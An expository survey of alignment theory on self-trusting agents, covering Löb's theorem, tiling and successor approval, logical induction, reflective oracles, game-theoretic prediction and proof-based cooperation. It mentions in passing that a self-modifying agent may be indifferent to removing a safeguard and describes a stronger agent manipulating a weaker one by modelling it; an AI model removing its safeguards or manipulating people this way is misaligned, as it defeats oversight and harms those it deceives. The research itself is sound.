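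One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's partial remedies, called parametric polymorphism, leaves the number of remaining steps open. The system has a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. For every sentence A(κ), it has the axiom that if κ is above 0 and the system proves A(κ), then A(κ−1) is true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the conclusion is A(κ−1) rather than A(κ).

These axioms hold for every value of κ. If κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the system proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms mean when κ is n+1.

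Suppose the agent at the dam has the goal "no flood in the next κ days". Its successor takes over tomorrow and acts only if it can prove that there will be no flood in the κ days from tomorrow. The agent can conclude that there will be no flood in the κ−1 days from tomorrow. If it can also prove that today is safe, there will be no flood in the κ days from today, which is its goal. It can therefore approve a successor with the same system and the same rule, and so can every later agent.

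The remedy works better for goals of avoiding something than for goals of achieving something. An agent whose goal is to press a button within κ days must press it today, since κ may be 0. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because an agent that could fully trust its successors might never press the button. Each agent in an endless line could prove that the next one will make sure somebody presses it, and so leave the job to that agent. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

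### Keeping the belief in soundness outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes a way around the problem that leaves the logic unchanged. Anyone who uses a logic L to decide what to do already assumes that L's conclusions are true of the world. The post calls this assumption a metalogical belief because it concerns how L relates to the world and isn't a sentence of L. An agent that holds this belief about its own proofs in L should also hold it about anyone else's, so it can accept a successor's conclusions without proving in L that L is sound.

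A critic replied in the discussion that the proposal did not explain how the belief affects what the agent does. If the agent adds "L is sound" to its axioms, it reasons in a stronger system, L′. It can then trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, including itself. If it instead adds "L and this very belief are sound", the system becomes inconsistent by Löb's theorem. And if the belief doesn't affect its decisions, the agent is the same as the one in the original paper and has the same problem.

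The post's answer is that both agents could believe L is sound but accept only proofs in L, so that neither needs to trust anything stronger. This works for a subordinate that only proves things, but not for a line of successors. The first agent decides to build the subordinate because it believes L is sound, so an agent that acts only on proofs in L could not make the same decision. If the subordinate may also act on that belief, its builder has to trust L′. The proposal therefore gains one generation, as adding one level to the chain would.

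The critic's distinction between what an agent acts on and what it explicitly endorses is still useful. The agent at the dam acts on T's proofs every day although T never proves that they are reliable, and Löb's theorem allows this. A problem arises only when the agent's own rule requires the explicit endorsement, as it does when the agent has to approve a successor.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

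In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, argued on LessWrong that the Löbian obstacle was a poor choice of research problem. He wrote that people seem able to predict their own future behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and that he had seen no argument that an AI system should be different. He added that undecidability rarely causes trouble in practice, and that programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable.

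Steinhardt gave an example of how a self-modifying program could check a proposed new version of itself. It would divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every transition between groups that the new version might cause, including any it was unsure about. Because the resulting diagram is finite, the program could check it completely without running into undecidability. The analysis sometimes rejects a safe version, but it never accepts an unsafe one if the model of the world is right. If the analysis returns "unsure", the program can propose a different modification, so it can choose successors that are easy to analyse.

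Benja Fallenstein, who was writing a paper on the obstacle, replied that this missed the argument. Everyone in the discussion knew that a checker can succeed on useful classes of programs without succeeding on all of them. MIRI's work had started from the strategy of requiring a proof for every modification, which Steinhardt also suggested, but that strategy fails for the successors that matter.

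Fallenstein imagined a long line of systems in which the millionth uses designs that neither the first system nor its makers could understand. Nobody can check the millionth system's workings in advance, so the only argument for its safety is that its builder builds only safe systems, and so on back to the first. The first system must reason the same way about its descendants, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so by proof. Fallenstein added that Steinhardt used the same reasoning when he assumed that a modification with a safety proof would be safe.

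Fallenstein was right on this point. Undecidability applies to checkers that must handle every program, so one can avoid it by choosing the programs, but the Löbian obstacle arises for the program that the agent has most reason to choose. An analyser that may return "unsure" would do so for every successor whose safety depends on the truth of its own future proofs.

Steinhardt's method does work for successors that are safe for some other reason. At the dam, the groups of states might be "low", "normal" and "high" water, and the analyser might establish that the new version never opens the main gate when the water is high, however it reasons. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can state in advance the limits that a much more capable successor must stay within, in a form that a simple analysis can check. For a dam they probably can. Fallenstein doubted that anyone could do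 this for a system that goes out into the world and redesigns itself, at least without limits that restrict the system too much.

Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on a probabilistic approach to the problem, replied to the point about people that their being able to do something doesn't make it unimportant to understand how they do it. He said that no known formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He agreed with Steinhardt that MIRI had overstated the significance of Christiano's own result, and said that an agent need not prove things about itself if it can form justified beliefs in other ways.

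Steinhardt's example of human reasoning shows that the obstacle does not limit all agents, since people trust their own future judgement without formal proof. Fallenstein accepted this, but thought human judgement too unreliable for a system that modifies itself many times. If each change independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that a thousand changes are all safe is about 37%. Another participant added that a wrong prediction about a change to the decision procedure affects every later decision, unlike a wrong prediction about a single decision.

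This is a good argument for demanding high reliability, but a weaker one for demanding formal proof. Fallenstein presented proof only as the one method known to offer enough confidence. A proof's guarantee also depends on an accurate description of the world. If the model of the dam leaves out a second reservoir upstream, the town can flood even if every proof is valid.

When Steinhardt asked for a concrete example, Fallenstein could describe toy agents that run into the obstacle but not a realistic one, saying that nobody knew how to write down a realistic general agent. Today's most capable systems are trained networks that do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. The obstacle therefore does not apply to them directly, but the question of when a system should rely on its own later judgement still does.

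Another participant suggested that an agent could run a modified copy of itself in simulation and observe the results. This avoids Löb's theorem, but it has the usual limits of testing.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Much of the later work replaced proofs with probabilities. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would approve its successors.

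In the same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They looked for a way to assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. Under their reflection principle, if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system is certain that this probability lies strictly between a and b.

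The obvious threat is a sentence that opposes the system's opinion of it, such as "the system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". There are three cases:

| Probability of the sentence | What the system is certain of | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | The probability is below 0.5, so the sentence is true | The probability should be 1: contradiction |
| 0.7 | The probability is above 0.5, so the sentence is false | The probability should be 0: contradiction |
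| 0.5 | The probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on | No contradiction |

In the last case, the system knows its own probability to any precision short of exactness. It can't tell whether the probability is just below 0.5, so it can give the sentence a probability of 0.5 without contradicting itself. If the principle required exact knowledge, the contradiction would return.

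Christiano et al. prove that such an assignment exists for all sentences at once, using a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that accurate public forecasts exist. The sentence's truth still depends on the probability the system assigns to it, but the system's slightly imprecise knowledge of its own probabilities makes that dependence smooth enough for a fixed point to exist.

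The proof gives no practical way to calculate the probabilities, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. The reflection principle lets a system know what it believes, but an agent deciding whether to rely on its future self also needs to know whether that self's beliefs will be accurate.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does have this kind of trust in its future beliefs. Each day it assigns probabilities to a finite but growing collection of mathematical sentences. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a contract that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A probability of 0.7 means that the program would buy or sell the contract for 0.7.

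A trader is any reasonably fast program that bets at these prices, with bets that vary continuously with the price. A trader exploits the market if it can win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market. The program achieves this by simulating more and more traders, limiting how much each can lose, and setting each day's prices so that the traders as a group can't profit. Calculating the prices again relies on a fixed point.

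An opposing sentence for this program would be "today's price of this sentence is below 0.8", with a new sentence for each day. If the price is 0.7, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys the contract wins 0.3. If the price is 0.9, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells the contract wins 0.9. If the price stayed at least 0.1 away from 0.8 on infinitely many days, a simple trader could win without limit, which the program rules out. The same reasoning applies to any distance, however small, so the price must converge to 0.8.

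A trader that buys below 0.8 and sells above it must bet almost nothing near 0.8, because its bets vary continuously with the price. It therefore wins little there. At a price of 0.79, for example, it might buy a hundredth of a contract and win 0.0021. The opposing sentence still defeats the program on any single day, since the sentence is true if its price is 0.7999 and false if its price is 0.8. But if the distance from 0.8 shrinks fast enough, the trader's total winnings stay below a fixed limit.

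The self-trust theorem is, roughly, that if the program supposes its price for a sentence will be above p on a specified later day, then its price today, given that supposition, is at least about p. For example, suppose the sentence is that a flood barrier will hold, stated as a claim about a mathematical model. If the program learns only that it will be 90% confident after another month of calculation, it should be about 90% confident now. A proof-based agent can't make the corresponding step from "I will prove this" to "this is true".

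The theorem can't hold with a sharp threshold because of the opposing sentence, "next month's price of this sentence is below 0.8." If next month's price is at least 0.8, the sentence is false. The program can work this out today, so today's price conditional on that should be near 0. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold, which gives almost the same weight to prices just above and just below 0.8. Within that band, the cases where the sentence is true and those where it is false balance out.

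Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the program comes to trust T, the formal system it learns from. For any computable function f, even one that grows extremely fast, the probability that the program assigns on day n to "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" converges to 1. The probability that it assigns to "T has no proof of a contradiction of any length" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, assuming that T neither proves nor refutes this statement. The program therefore becomes confident in all the reasoning it will ever carry out, without becoming certain that T is consistent.

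These results describe what happens eventually. They set no limit on how long the program takes to reach sensible prices on a particular question, and the program is far too slow to run on anything useful. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. The results also concern only beliefs, while a successor needs to make good decisions too.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

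In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions. One stage of an agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify that other stage when given the chance. They study agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

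Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to every possible situation. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, so that only the agent's outward behaviour affects the results. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. Both have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

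Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled every response doesn't need to trust later decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required a tiling result to allow for a successor whose actions the earlier agent can't predict. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses each action when the occasion arises.

An agent of this kind can have good reason to distrust itself. Suppose someone offers it a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and offers the buttons again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red. It would earn more by forcing all its choices to be green. Any theorem that the agent trusts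 itself therefore has to exclude such failures of coordination. The next version excludes them by assumption, and Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because they have assumed that its decisions are good.

Their main theorem needs less. Suppose that in the morning the agent at the dam can rewire itself so that it will open a particular gate in the evening. The proof compares this with leaving the evening decision open:

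1. Rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire and then opening that gate in the evening anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action without rewiring and an evening action.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if the evening action is "whichever belongs to the best combination", even if it hasn't worked out which one that is.
4. The evening action that belongs to the best combination is also the one that looks best when the agent considers the evening separately.
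5. The agent knows that in the evening it will choose the action that looks best. So leaving the decision open is at least as good as rewiring.

The second step follows from the meaning of "best", but the others need assumptions. The first step assumes a version of fairness, and also that a self-modification changes the response to only one other situation without causing further modifications. The fourth step's assumption excludes cases like the two buttons.

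The third step has the same role that soundness had for the proof-based agent. It goes from "my later self will choose what it calculates to be best" to "the result will be as good as the best". Löb's theorem allows an agent to expect this, but Demski and colleagues assume the expectation and don't derive it. They call the assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their proofs as sketches.

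*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, the error does not grow through the rest of the proof, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than leaving the choice open. At the dam, an agent that undervalues its evening judgement by up to $3 might give up as much as $3 to bind itself in the morning. To be sure of reaching full trust, the agent would have to learn to value its future choices correctly in every situation a modification could affect, and the argument does not guarantee that it can.

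Even without any error, the theorems show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so it may be indifferent between keeping a safeguard and removing it. They also hold whatever the agent values, so they apply equally to an agent that wants to flood the town and one that wants to protect it.

Demski and colleagues hope to combine their theorem with logical induction, so that the agent's trust in its later decisions rests on a realistic account of limited computation. They face two problems. Updateless decision theory relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which are arbitrary in a logical inductor. It also needs a probability for every state of belief the agent might later have, but a sentence listing all the agent's probabilities at a given time is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability by then. Unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat extends the probabilities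 to these very long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions will be enough for a better theorem, but they have not proved one.

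## Proofs about agents that predict each other

An agent deciding whether to trust its successor can usually assume that they have similar goals. Agents with different goals also need to predict each other, and sometimes a contradiction arises simply because both are trying to win.

### Matching pennies between two programs

In matching pennies, two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the choices match and pays player 2 a dollar if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are programs with unlimited time and that each has the other's full source code, which the recursion theorem allows.

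Suppose that each program predicts the other correctly and then makes its best choice. If player 1 chooses heads, player 2 predicts this and chooses tails. But player 1 predicts tails and so chooses tails, which contradicts its choice of heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. If each program instead tries to run the other, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1 and so on, and neither ever chooses.

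Player 1 copies the choice it predicts player 2 will make, and player 2 does the opposite of what it predicts player 1 will do. Applying both rules in turn flips any starting choice, so there is no fixed point. If both players wanted to match, both would copy, and either heads or tails would be consistent.

More computing power does not solve the problem. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a universal machine can predict an opposing machine perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. Even a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would not be enough, because the opponent could have one too, and the device cannot in general predict programs that use it.

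In the halting proof, someone writes the program P to defeat a checker, but player 2 opposes player 1's prediction because it wants the dollar. A smuggler choosing between two roads has a similar incentive to avoid the one he expects a customs officer to watch. Excluding such opponents as pathological would mean excluding every competent opponent.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by allowing mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with certain probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. Predicting an opponent then means knowing these probabilities, which both players can do without contradiction. But heads and tails are equally good against such an opponent, so it is not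 obvious why a player would choose each with probability 1/2.

### Learning to predict an opponent

One answer is that players learn the equilibrium by playing repeatedly. In a repeated game, a strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history, perhaps with some randomness. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them on what they see, and always choose the best response given those beliefs. They proved that if each player's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, the players learn to predict each other and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. They called this probability a "grain of truth".

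*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many games, if players' beliefs about each other's strategies are sufficiently diverse, each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play.

A player cannot have beliefs that allow for every strategy because, as in Putnam's argument, for any way of forecasting, some strategy does the opposite of what it predicts. Nachbar therefore restricts the players' beliefs to a set of "conventional" strategies. The set must be neutral, which means roughly that it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike, and includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that randomizes, the set must also include a deterministic one that only makes choices the randomizing one might make. One such set is the strategies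 that a program of limited length can carry out.

Nachbar's simplest set has three members: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip in every round. Suppose each player gives some probability to all three, and both start with heads. Player 1 rules out "always tails" and plays heads from then on, to match. Player 2 plays tails from then on, to differ. Player 1 then sees a tail after a head, concludes that player 2 is flipping a coin, and has no reason to change. It can keep losing every round while certain that its opponent is random. Player 2 wins every round after the first, believing that player 1 always plays heads, though neither player is using a strategy from the set.

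In general, suppose that player 1 has a conventional deterministic strategy, s, that is a best response to its beliefs. Because the set of conventional strategies is neutral, it contains a strategy for player 2 that beats s in every round of matching pennies. If player 1's beliefs allowed it to learn to predict that strategy, it would come to expect to lose every round. Flipping a coin would then be better than continuing with s, so s would not be a best response. The same argument covers random strategies, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that only makes choices the random one might make, and at least one of those is conventional.

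Adding more complicated strategies to the set also makes the best response more complicated, so it stays outside the set. This resembles Legg's result that a predictor of all simple sequences must be complex. If the set contains every strategy, it includes the best response, but no agent can learn to predict every strategy in it.

Players in a Nash equilibrium do predict each other and respond best, but Nachbar concludes that their beliefs must already be partly coordinated before play begins, so repeated play by merely cautious players does not fully explain equilibrium. He does not claim that learning must fail or even that failure is likely. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the theorem to a wider class of beliefs. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that players only need to be able to learn *optimal* play, not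 every conventional strategy, and that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. In coordination games, an accurate prediction gives no player a reason to act against it.

### Opponents with private tastes

Nachbar's theorem depends on which beliefs count as neutral. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) allows any beliefs and any learning method, but assumes that the players do not know each other's payoffs exactly.

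In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for small treats. If both choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A chooses heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and otherwise A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows only their own tastes. Suppose that after ten days B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will choose heads. B will randomize only if heads and tails are exactly equally attractive, which requires

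0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

where u is how much B likes each outcome. If B's tastes are real numbers drawn at random from some interval, the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. It remains zero over the whole game, because there are only countably many histories and each leads to one prediction. B will therefore definitely choose heads or definitely choose tails. The same is true of A, so if both predicted well, they would be back in the contradiction between the two programs. On any given day at least one of them must be predicting badly.

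This argument covers players who care only about the current day. Foster and Young also prove the result for players who plan ahead, which is harder because such players can react to each other's past choices in complicated ways. The theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Each player's payoffs are shifted by small random amounts that only that player knows. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* states that the predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, so they can still be good in many rounds.

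The players in this proof are ordinary except that they are perfectly rational, so they take the better option however small the difference. Suppose the prize is one dollar and the private shifts are at most one cent. If both players flipped a fair coin every round, each could predict the other's probabilities perfectly, and neither could gain more than a cent per round by doing something else. The theorem rules out this behavior because a perfectly rational player would change strategy to gain even a fraction of a cent. So it doesn't show that approximately rational players can't predict each other.

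An outside observer may also see something that looks like equilibrium. When two people play matching pennies using a learning rule called fictitious play, each assumes that the opponent chooses heads with some fixed probability, estimates that probability from past rounds, and responds accordingly. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach one half, although typically neither player ever randomizes, so each is wrong about how the other chooses.

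### An oracle that may answer at random

The theorems leave open whether any rich set of strategies contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Fallenstein and colleagues showed how to build one using an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult and that need not be computable. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any probability of saying yes.

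This last rule defeats the diagonal construction. Let M be the program that queries the oracle on whether M's own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes and M would always return 0, so the probability would be 0. If it were below 0.5, M would always return 1, so the probability would be 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, with the oracle answering yes half the time. If M uses a threshold of 0.7 instead, the oracle answers yes 30% of the time and M returns 1 with probability 0.7.

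M still does the opposite of every answer it receives. But the answer is about the probability of M's action, so doing the opposite once does not make it false. M's response jumps at the threshold, like that of the opposing rainmaker, and the oracle fills the gap because it can answer with any probability there. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can do this for all programs at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that allow a range of responses.

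An agent can now choose between two actions without simulating anybody. It describes a program that returns 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly if action 1 has the higher expected payoff, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. In matching pennies, player 1's question comes down to whether player 2 is more likely than not to choose heads:

| Player 2's chance of heads | Player 1's choice | Player 2's best reply | Consistent? |
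|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | Always heads | Always tails | No |
| Less than 1/2 | Always tails | Always heads | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Whatever the oracle answers | Either, if player 1 chooses heads half the time | Yes |

The table rules out everything except the Nash equilibrium, and the players reach it without intending to randomize, because the randomness is in the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in every such game, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. In a game where both players want to match, one oracle may lead them both to heads and another to tails. The choice of oracle is thus the source of coordination that Nachbar said was needed.

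### A set of strategies with a grain of truth

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to address Kalai and Lehrer's question. Their set contains every strategy that a program can follow if it can flip coins and consult a shared reflective oracle, so it includes every computable strategy. A best response to beliefs over this set is also in the set, because a program can choose the better of two actions with one query to the oracle.

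An agent can combine its beliefs over all the programs on the list into one mixture, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction. Without the oracle, that mixture is uncomputable because some programs never return a forecast. The oracle removes this problem by answering questions about a program that may run forever as if the program had some definite probability of each output, so every program on the list counts as a strategy.

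Putnam's opposing strategy, which used to defeat every forecaster, is then in the set too. It uses the oracle to find which choice the mixture gives the higher probability, and makes the other one. If the mixture gives this strategy a starting weight of 1/1,000, the mixture's total loss can exceed the strategy's by at most about 10 bits. Whenever the mixture gives one choice even a slightly higher probability, the strategy's choice is certain, so the strategy loses nothing and the mixture loses more than one bit. On average, this happens fewer than ten times. In all other rounds the mixture's forecast must be exactly one half, and the strategy chooses at random, in the long run with nearly equal chances.

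Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper was the first to solve the problem but did not fully state or prove a solution in Kalai and Lehrer's own setting, where players know the game and play a best response to their beliefs. They supply the missing proof. In a known repeated game, players whose beliefs cover the whole set eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads close to half the time.

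Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who don't know the game, or even that they have opponents. A player who always responds best to its beliefs may never find out that they are wrong, because trying something else looks too dangerous. They therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With this method, in every computable game, the probability that each player is within any given margin of a best response converges to 1.

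These strategies are limit-computable, like Solomonoff's forecasts. They are therefore more definite than what an arbitrary oracle would provide, but nobody can run them with a known error.

The result doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem because the set is not neutral in his sense. It contains random strategies without a deterministic counterpart, meaning a deterministic strategy in the set that makes only choices the random one might make. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a diagonal construction. In round t, their strategy queries the oracle for what the t-th program on the list is more likely to do, and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, say at number 40, so the diagonal strategy is certain to differ from it in round 40.

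Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it requires payoffs that can be shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle's set has only countably many members. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equally attractive. In Foster and Young's example, the oracle could give the one prediction that leaves B indifferent.

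All the players must consult the *same* reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify as a model of people. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two strangers who approximated different reflective oracles could expect different equilibria and mispredict each other.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

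Players whose interests partly coincide can both benefit from predicting each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player earns more by defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

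The players may instead be programs that read each other's text before choosing. An early idea, which Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004 and Lance Fortnow in 2009, was for a program to cooperate if the other is identical to it. This is fragile, because renaming a variable in one program ends the cooperation.

A more flexible program looks for a proof, in the formal system T, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Suppose two such programs meet, and let C be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If T proves C, then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so C is true. This argument can be formalized in T using the two programs' texts, so T proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, T then proves C. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate, although their texts may be completely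 different.

Löb's theorem, which prevents the agent at the dam from approving its own copy, here guarantees that the two programs cooperate. Neither program has to assume that everything T proves is true. If T proves only true sentences, a defector cannot exploit such a program, because T cannot prove that the defector will cooperate.

A program that searches for proofs without a length limit may never stop, and one with a limit may miss the proof it needs. Löb's theorem in its usual form guarantees only that a proof of C exists, without bounding its length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited resources and used it to show that bounded agents can also cooperate in this way. As Critch points out, this cooperation doesn't depend on how the opponent is implemented, unlike cooperation based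 on testing whether the programs are identical.

This approach requires that players can read each other's real programs and prove facts about them. It also requires a game in which both players can gain by cooperating. In matching pennies, one player's win is the other's loss. According to *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, if the players of that game choose, possibly at random, among agents that act on such proofs, then for any strategy of one player the other has a strategy that wins almost every time, so there is no Nash equilibrium. This is because any probability distribution over these agents puts nearly all its weight on finitely many of them, and the other player can choose an agent that beats all of those.

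### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the self-referential sentence ψ. James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation. His lemma states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. Its proof needs only two of the three facts about T used for Löb's theorem: (a) if T proves a sentence, T proves that it proves that sentence, and (b) T can combine a proof of an implication with a proof of its first part.

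| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Logic: if x is true, it follows from anything |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, (a) and (b) |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4 and (a) |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The sentence □x → x then means that if the group provably cooperates, it cooperates. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. Suppose that each member cooperates if it finds a proof that the group is trustworthy. T can verify from their programs that line 3 holds, so T proves that everyone cooperates. In words, provable cooperation implies provable trustworthiness (line 2), which leads the group to cooperate (line 3). So the group is trustworthy (line 4), this is provable (line 5), and the group therefore cooperates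 (line 6).

The lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does, because line 3 implies line 4, which is exactly what Löb's theorem requires. The lemma is useful because the members can choose a rule that makes line 3 true. Löb's theorem is still needed to show that the rule is safe. If a member finds a proof of □x → x, then by Löb's theorem T proves x, so everybody cooperates if T proves only true sentences. Therefore, a member who is certain to defect can never trick the others into cooperating.

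Each member's program depends on a claim about all the members, including itself, so the group is self-referential even though no line of the proof uses a sentence constructed to refer to itself. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that proofs of cooperation found this way are about a third as long or complex as those that use Löb's theorem, which matters for agents with limited time.

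*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, the family of logics in which (a) and (b) hold. Because Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, some researchers hope that the lemma's generality will let agents cooperate on the basis of high probability instead of proof. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

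### "Diagonalizing" a weaker agent

Some writers on AI safety use "diagonalization" more loosely. In the LessWrong post *Diagonalization*, habryka (2025) considers a stronger agent that can easily predict everything a weaker one will do, including how it will react to the stronger agent's attempts to predict it. The stronger agent can then try out its possible actions on a model of the weaker one and choose whichever gets the best result, which he calls diagonalizing against the weaker agent. In matching pennies, a player 2 that can run player 1's deterministic program before choosing its own move wins every round.

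In the halting proof, P also succeeds by running the checker and then acting, but P is built only to make the checker's verdict wrong. Habryka's stronger agent wants some result in the world, and the weaker agent may not be making any prediction. For example, a con artist who knows exactly which story a victim will believe can get what he wants without making the victim's predictions wrong.

Habryka divides the attack into three steps: learning how the target works, using that model to predict its behaviour, and searching for inputs that produce the desired response. He recommends that the target make these steps harder by ignoring channels that the opponent controls, removing the opponent from its surroundings, or acting unpredictably. Acting unpredictably is the mixed strategy of matching pennies, where a player 1 that flips a coin wins half the time on average however well player 2 understands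 it, as long as player 2 can't see the coin. Habryka acknowledges that the model leaves out other parties, such as auditors and allies, who are often the best protection in practice.

The post also claimed that if one agent can predict another, the second can't predict the first, because this would lead to an infinite regress. A commenter replied that this is true only if one of them acts contrary to the other's prediction, as P does with its checker. Two programs can also refer to each other without creating a regress. For example, a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, and neither contains the other.

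The cooperating programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma support the commenter, because each proves what the other will do without simulating it. The regress appears when each player tries to predict the other by running it. In matching pennies, the contradiction remains even without simulation, because one player wants the prediction to be wrong. Habryka accepted the point and said he had revised his proof, but he still wanted a word for simulating others to get around their predictions. The closest he had found was "leveling", a poker term for trying to out-think an opponent who is doing the same.

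## Decision problems that contain a predictor of the agent

In matching pennies, each player has to predict the other. Decision theory also has problems in which only one side predicts, and the agent's reward depends on what the predictor expected it to do. We can describe the agent's policy as a map from predictions it might hear to actions. A prediction is correct if an agent who hears it acts as predicted, so the correct predictions are the fixed points of the map.

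### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. Beforehand, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

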